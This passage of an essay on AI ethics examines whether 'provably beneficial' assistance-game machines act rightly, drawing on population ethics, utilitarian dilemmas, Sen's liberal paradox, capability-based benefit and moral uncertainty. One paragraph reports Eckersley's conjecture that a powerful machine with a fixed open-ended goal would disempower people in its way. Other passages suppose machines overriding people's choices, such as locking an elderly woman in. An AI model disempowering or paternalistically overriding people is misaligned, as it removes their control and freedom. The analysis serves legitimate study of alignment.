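- **Quality.** Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
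- **Inequality aversion.** If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two equal populations are the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose that 1,000 people at welfare level 100 are the kind of population the quality condition describes, and that a million people are enough for inequality aversion.

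| Population | Members | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | n/a |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

So D is better than A. But everyone in D has very low welfare, so the quality condition implies that A is at least as good as D. No consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

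Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because a supervisor who compared these populations two at a time would produce the same cycle. Philosophers often respond by giving up one of the conditions, and some, such as Michael Huemer, accept the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these answers into a machine while philosophers disagree so much. Russell's machines avoid the choice by serving the preferences of people who already exist, but Eckersley warns that this could amount to a dictatorship of the present.

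Eckersley proposes making the machine's objective uncertain instead. In one version, the machine treats some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the comparisons in the circle have to be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it. In another version, the machine assigns a probability to each possible ranking. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken. With n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

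Eckersley conjectures that a powerful machine with a definite, open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower people who might get in its way, and that one with uncertain objectives would tolerate them unless they threatened many different goals. Nobody has proved either claim. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a reason to doubt the second: a machine can average over any uncertainty it cannot resolve, which leaves it with one definite objective. A machine that maximises expected value in this way has a complete ranking again, and so must break one of Arrhenius's conditions.

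An uncertain objective therefore matters only if the machine also uses a different decision rule. Eckersley suggests that the machine could act when one option is more likely than any other to be best, by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. That would at least keep people involved in the choice, although it could not involve those whose existence depends on the outcome.

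## Beneficial and morally right

Suppose a machine produces more benefit for everyone than any alternative would. According to step E, producing the most benefit is right. This is a moral claim, so no theorem about assistance games can establish it, and someone can accept every earlier step and still reject it.

The people who accept it are utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that an act is right if and only if it produces the greatest possible balance of good over bad. This looks like a single idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven separate claims within it, and a person can consistently accept some of them and reject others. Step E relies on three claims in particular:

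- Only consequences matter (consequentialism).
- Among consequences, only welfare matters (welfarism).
- More total welfare is always better, however it is distributed, and the right act is the one that produces the most.

### Killing one to save five

Suppose a hospital lets a machine decide which operations to perform. Five patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and a man who has come in for routine tests has organs that would suit all five. If the surgeons kill him for his organs, the five will live and nobody will ever find out, so by step E the machine should order the operation.

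Most people find this abominable, because they think the man has a right to life. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes rights as claims that "resist aggregation" and forbid doing certain things to a person, even for a larger total benefit.

Some utilitarians accept the killing. They reply that our moral intuitions developed in normal situations, and that no real hospital could be so sure of keeping the secret. Others count one killing as a worse outcome than five natural deaths, so that the machine should leave the man alone. But if the five are dying because someone tried to murder them, killing the sixth man results in one killing instead of five, and most people still think it would be wrong.

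Another reply is that value can depend on who is acting. From a surgeon's point of view, a killing she commits may be worse than killings by other people, so she can refuse to operate even if an observer would rank the outcomes the other way. In an assistance game, the robot has no reward separate from the human's, so the game can accommodate this view only if the human cares more about killings by her robot than about killings by strangers.

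Utilitarians also distinguish the test of whether an act is right from the method for deciding what to do. Similarly, the laws of physics determine where a golf ball goes, but golfers don't calculate forces before each shot. Surgeons who tried to calculate the best outcome every time would make terrible mistakes, so a utilitarian can tell them to follow a rule against killing patients. This argument for rules doesn't apply to the machine in Russell's theorem, which is assumed to calculate perfectly. But real machines may have the wrong prior or a misplaced plus sign, so even a utilitarian has reason to give them firm rules.

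Such rules may be hard to build in. Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning and utilitarianism have much the same structure, since both maximise a total over time. The most promising way to add constraints in 2020 required engineers to specify them completely in advance, and the resulting systems tended to follow them only approximately.

### Keeping a promise

Suppose an assistant has promised a neighbour a lift to the station, which is worth 10 units of welfare to him. A stranger then asks for a lift at the same time, which would be worth 11 to her. These figures already include the neighbour's disappointment and any loss of trust. If only consequences for welfare matter, the assistant should break the promise. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected in 1930 that a slight gain in happiness doesn't justify breaking one's word.

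A consequentialist can reply that false beliefs are bad in themselves. The assistant led the neighbour to believe that it would come, and breaking the promise would make that belief false. If this is as bad as losing 2 units of welfare, the neighbour gets the lift. This reply keeps consequentialism but gives up welfarism, because it counts the false belief as bad regardless of its effect on the neighbour's welfare.

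Because Russell's definition concerns expected results, it does avoid one difficulty faced by utilitarians who judge acts by their actual results. If a woman buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes, these utilitarians have to say that she acted wrongly, even if she isn't to blame.

### What else might matter

Welfarism also has trouble with values that don't seem to depend on anyone's welfare. The freedom to leave one's country seems valuable even to someone who never wants to leave. Gabriel adds that the natural environment may have value of its own.

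A preferentist can answer that people care about freedom and forests, and that Russell's machines count everything people care about. But those machines would protect a forest only while enough people wanted it. If everyone lost interest, cutting it down for a small convenience would become the best thing to do. Someone who thinks the forest has value of its own would say that people had made a mistake.

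Even a strict welfarist should see a problem in how Russell's machines would treat animals. Classical utilitarians counted the pleasure and pain of every creature that can feel, but these machines count animals only to the extent that people care about them. If a farm machine could make eggs slightly cheaper by keeping hens in pain, and no customer ever thought about the hens, doing so might satisfy the most human preferences but fail the utilitarian test of producing the most welfare.

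### Who gets the benefit

Suppose a machine can bring about either of two outcomes for a village of ten people. In one, a single villager has a welfare level of 100 and the other nine have 1 each, for a total of 109. In the other, everyone has 10, for a total of 100. If more total welfare is always better, the machine should choose the first.

Utilitarians often reply that equal shares usually produce the most welfare anyway, because £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That is a good argument about money, but it doesn't apply to this example because the figures already measure welfare.

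Prioritarians instead give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. One way is to add up the square roots of people's welfare levels. The unequal village then scores 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 and the equal one scores 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6. This rule still judges acts only by their consequences for welfare and still maximises a total. But it departs from Harsanyi's weighted sum, and somebody has to decide how much extra weight the badly off should get.

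One can also deny that the right act must be the best one. On a "satisficing" view, which Gabriel discusses, morality requires only that people have enough. This would let Robbie stay and cook Harriet's dinner, but only if someone could say how much help for people in Somalia is enough.

### When everyone prefers less liberty

Even a benefit that everyone prefers can conflict with personal freedom. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making social choices can always do both of these things:

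- follow the preferences of everyone when they are unanimous;
- let at least two people each decide at least one matter for themselves.

His example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. These utilities fit their preferences:

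| | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody reads it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If each man decides what he reads, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. But both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. According to Econlib, respecting both men's liberty and their unanimous preference produces a circular ranking, in which nobody reading is better than Prude reading, which is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading.

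A robot that maximised the total would give the book to Prude and keep it from Lewd. Each man would be better off, by his own preferences, than without the robot. The robot would be provably beneficial to both, even though it would override each man's choice about what to read.

*Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2019) shows that one way to avoid Sen's paradox is to let people decide a matter only if their choice doesn't impose strong negative effects on others. But if Prude's disgust counts as such an effect, Lewd loses the right to read in private, which is the kind of choice liberals want to protect. Harsanyi's exclusion of external preferences works better here, because if the robot ignores what each man wants the other to read, it leaves the book with Lewd.

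The two men could also agree to exchange their rights. Few people would object, but the exchange would be acceptable because the men had consented to it. A robot that merely calculated that both would benefit would not have their consent.

### A definition of benefit based on freedom

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, Alex John London and Hoda Heidari make freedom central to their definition of benefit, building on Sen and Nussbaum's work on capabilities.

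The model starts with a person's resources, x, such as money, books or an AI system. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics, c, and on the society she lives in, s. A library book is of little use to someone who can't read or who lives hours from the nearest library. If f is a way of using her resources, the result is

b = f(x; s, c)

where b is a list of "functionings", the things she does and the states she is in. One such list describes one possible life. Q is the set of all the lives she could achieve by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

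London and Heidari evaluate these lives in two ways. The function r(b) gives her level of each basic capability, such as bodily health, friendship or control over her surroundings. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, and τ is the list of these minimums. (London and Heidari use θ for this list, but θ also stands for preferences in an assistance game.) Her real freedom, Q*, is the set of achievable lives that reach every minimum.

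The function v(b) gives a separate score for each of her considered goals, such as family or career, without combining them. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. M is the set of achievable lives that no other achievable life beats. The model doesn't rank the lives in M, and she may have good reason to choose any of them.

An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it meets both of these conditions:

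- It leaves her at least one life that reaches every minimum, so Q* is not empty.
- For every life in M, it leaves her some life that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

Either of the following is sufficient for what London and Heidari call meaningful benefit:

- It improves her real freedom. Every life in Q* still has an equally good or better counterpart, as measured by basic capabilities, and at least one is better.
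- It advances her life plans. Every life in M still has an equally good or better counterpart, as measured by her goals, and at least one is better.

A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone would usually be only a weak benefit, because it gives her a new option without doing much for her capabilities or goals.

The formula for improving real freedom needs a small correction. As printed, it requires that the person already had at least one acceptable life available, so giving one to someone who had none wouldn't count as an improvement. But London and Heidari regard enabling people to reach a minimum for the first time as the most significant kind of benefit.

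### A monitor in the living room

Suppose an older woman lives alone, and her son wants to install a device that detects falls and reports her movements to him. She cares about privacy and safety, and can live in her own home or with her son. Suppose also that her life would reach the basic minimums under any of these arrangements.

| Life | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Own home, no monitor | 8 | 5 |
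| Son's home | 3 | 7 |
| Own home with monitor | 4 | 8 |

An assistance game needs one utility function. Suppose she gives privacy a weight of 0.4 and safety a weight of 0.6. Living at home is then worth 6.2 without the monitor and 6.4 with it, so the monitor makes her better off even if she can't turn it off.

By London and Heidari's definition, a device that she can't turn off is impermissible, because it takes away her option of living at home unmonitored and neither remaining option gives her as much privacy. If she can turn it off, she keeps both of her earlier options and gains one that is better than living with her son. The device then advances her life plans even if she never turns it on, because the definition measures what she is able to choose. In an assistance game, by contrast, a device she never used would be worth nothing to her.

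The verdicts differ mainly because London and Heidari don't combine her goals. If v gave each life a single score, M would contain only her best lives, and the second condition would require only that the best available score not fall. That requirement is close to the non-negative value result for assistance games.

A robot in an assistance game might also offer her a switch, but only if doing so increased her expected utility. If the robot were certain of her weights, any chance of her turning the monitor off by mistake would count against offering the switch, unless she also valued having one.

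The minimums rule out other trade-offs. Suppose the device could instead lock her in, with a score of 1 for privacy and 10 for safety. If her weight on privacy were only 0.2, this would be worth 8.2, compared with 7.2 for the monitor, so a robot that maximised her utility would lock the door. London and Heidari's first condition would forbid this if it left her no way of living with enough control over her surroundings. London and Heidari would generally let her choose such a life herself, provided she really could do otherwise.

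### Help, paternalism and worse

The same monitor can be involved in several different wrongs. London and Heidari use a similar case to distinguish some of them:

| Wrong | What might happen | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | The son installs it because he values her safety above her privacy, though she does not | He replaces her idea of a good life with his own |
| Coercion | He threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it | He makes her other options worse when he has no right to |
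| Deception | He hides how much it records | He controls what she knows so that she will choose what he wants |
| Exploitation | The manufacturer profits from her recordings and gives her no fair return | It uses her for someone else's material gain |
| Domination | Someone uses the device to control whom she sees | She has to serve another person's goals, whatever her own are |

The other wrongs are forms of domination. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that a definition of freedom based on the absence of domination is also vulnerable to a version of Sen's theorem. So replacing preferences with freedom doesn't remove the conflict with unanimity.

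An assistance game can count these wrongs only if the woman has preferences against them. If she never discovered the hidden recording and had no preference about it, the deception would not reduce the robot's score.

Paternalism is sometimes justified. In London and Heidari's example, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls him off. This is acceptable because she knows where he would choose to go, he is unaware of a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and pulling his arm is proportionate, whereas stopping the whole train would not be.

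By these tests, the monitor could turn off the gas if it leaked while the woman was asleep. But it couldn't report her visitors to her son for her own good, because there would be time to ask her first. London and Heidari warn against designing machines to be paternalistic in general, because helpers are often wrong about what someone values.

London and Heidari's model doesn't provide a quantity to maximise. If several devices meet both conditions and improve different parts of a person's life, the model may not identify the best one. It also doesn't include a proof that any machine meets the conditions. One could try to use them as a safety specification, but a verifier would need to know the person's goals and every life open to her. London and Heidari don't currently intend anyone to automate the test, and offer it as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists.

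They also present their two conditions as necessary for permissibility, but don't claim they are sufficient. A device could meet both for the woman and still wrong her visitors by recording them. The model doesn't specify how to rank different people's claims, so it can't replace step E with a complete account of right action.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks what a machine should be aligned with in the first place. He distinguishes six answers that people often confuse:

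| Target | The machine does | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may follow them too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean | I may be misinformed or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may be addicted, malicious or used to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I could still want to harm myself or others |
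| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Something can benefit me and still be wrong, such as theft |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about values |

Russell's preferences, which assume full information, are closest to the fourth row. A machine aligned with people's interests, the fifth row, would not help them harm themselves. But punishing an innocent man to prevent a riot might benefit a society and still be wrong, so Gabriel concludes that machines should not be aligned with interests alone.

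Gabriel therefore favours the last row, with moral principles that leave people free to direct their machines within limits. He thinks finding the true moral theory is the wrong aim. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he argues that reasonable people will continue to disagree about morality. Even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by argument, so building it into a powerful machine would mean imposing it on them.

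He proposes looking for fair principles that people can accept for their own different reasons, and considers three ways to find them. One is to start from existing agreement, such as the wide support for human rights. This works best for prohibitions, such as those against violence. Rights to goods such as health care would give a machine more guidance, but they have less support.

A second method is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want machines to be safe and probably to allow human control. They might also require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off.

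The remaining option is for people to discuss and vote on the principles. Voting can make a decision legitimate even for those who disagree with it, though it brings back the paradoxes of social choice.

People may agree on a word but disagree about what it requires. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but that interpretations of those principles differed. Many of the guidelines came from companies, and Africa and South America were underrepresented.

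A principle can also have wide support and still be wrong. Gabriel acknowledges that people have accepted serious injustices in the past and may be doing so now, and he warns against tying machines too closely to present-day morality. His method may show that nobody is imposing their values on everyone else. That is a good reason to use the method for a machine that serves millions of people, but it doesn't show that the machine acts rightly.

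### Rules for a job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Gabriel's moral target is too abstract to guide designers, which is one reason they prefer negotiated norms for each role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet standards for good assistance.

An assistant might be held to four standards. It should recognise that it may not know what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It should let her values change without manipulating them. It should refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

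In their view, companies already do something like this when they train chatbots. Raters judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, and they can do that without wanting the answer for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This also affects how developers should combine the ratings. If most raters don't notice a certain insult, the system will learn from a majority vote that the insult is harmless. It may be better to give more weight to ratings from the people the insult is aimed at.

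Residents, relatives, nurses and manufacturers might agree that the monitor should report falls but not visitors, explain what it records and let the resident pause it. The monitor could follow these rules without calculating how much each resident values privacy.

One objection is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can sometimes work out what people would agree to if they negotiated. Different groups can also use different systems when those systems hardly affect outsiders. Disagreement is most dangerous when one group's machine can seriously harm another group, but that is also when people have the strongest reason to accept at least minimal safety standards.

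I find it more worrying that negotiations can be unfair.

A woman who depends on her son for shopping and lifts may accept rules that she would reject if she could manage without him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require, in addition to mutual benefit, that designers be able to justify the norms to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This requirement protects the woman better, but somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable.

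### The preferentist's replies

Defenders of the preference-based view can answer that it already accounts for norms. If people want machines to keep promises and respect privacy, a machine that serves their preferences will do both. People who accept a set of rules for home monitors presumably do so because they prefer having those rules to not having them.

Preferentists can also defend norms as a way to satisfy preferences. Following agreed rules may satisfy more of them in the long run than calculating what to do each time, especially when the calculations are unreliable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that one could justify their proposal this way. A preferentist and a critic might then build the same monitor and disagree only about why its rules are right.

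The disagreement has practical consequences when the existing rules don't cover a case or people want to change them. A preferentist would choose the change that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever accept one scale for comparing all outcomes, and think they are more likely to agree on particular norms. That is plausible for home monitors, but norms can conflict too, and choosing between them requires judging which matters more.

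Edelman and colleagues add that a list of preferences can't distinguish moral progress from a change of taste. It would record that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not that they had good reasons to change their minds. A preferentist could reply that better-informed people would have rejected slavery all along. Even if that is true, the wrongness of slavery seems to depend on what it does to the enslaved rather than on what informed people would prefer.

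### Acting without knowing which theory is true

Someone who can't settle these disputes can treat them as a further kind of uncertainty. The simplest method assigns a probability to each moral theory and chooses the act with the highest expected moral value. Suppose the hospital's designers give utilitarianism a probability of 80 per cent and a theory of rights 20 per cent. For a utilitarian, killing one man to save five is worth a net 4 lives. If the theory of rights counts the killing as equivalent to a loss of X lives, its expected value is

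0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × X

which is negative whenever X is above 16. The machine should then leave the man alone, even though its designers think utilitarianism is probably true.

Choosing X is difficult because the two theories don't share a unit, just as Alice's and Bob's utilities don't. If the theory of rights forbids killing whatever the benefit, X is infinite, and the theory of rights determines the decision however unlikely that theory is to be correct.

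Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model is meant to avoid this by giving each theory seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates then bargain. Those for the theory of rights might give way on hospital budgets in return for a ban on killing patients. Delegates with few seats could therefore win on the issues that matter most to them, but they couldn't dictate everything.

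Both methods favour options that no plausible theory strongly condemns. A monitor that the woman can turn off, for example, offers nearly all of the safety and gives a defender of rights little to object to. A machine uncertain about morality would also have reason to avoid irreversible acts, because people might later discover that the acts were wrong.

Gabriel points out that this doesn't resolve disagreement, because people will assign different probabilities to the theories, and the designers would still have to justify theirs to everyone else. The robot in the assistance game can resolve its uncertainty by learning from a human who knows θ, but nobody knows which moral theory is true. A morally uncertain machine can still consult people and learn from their arguments, but it can't rely on any of them to have the answer.
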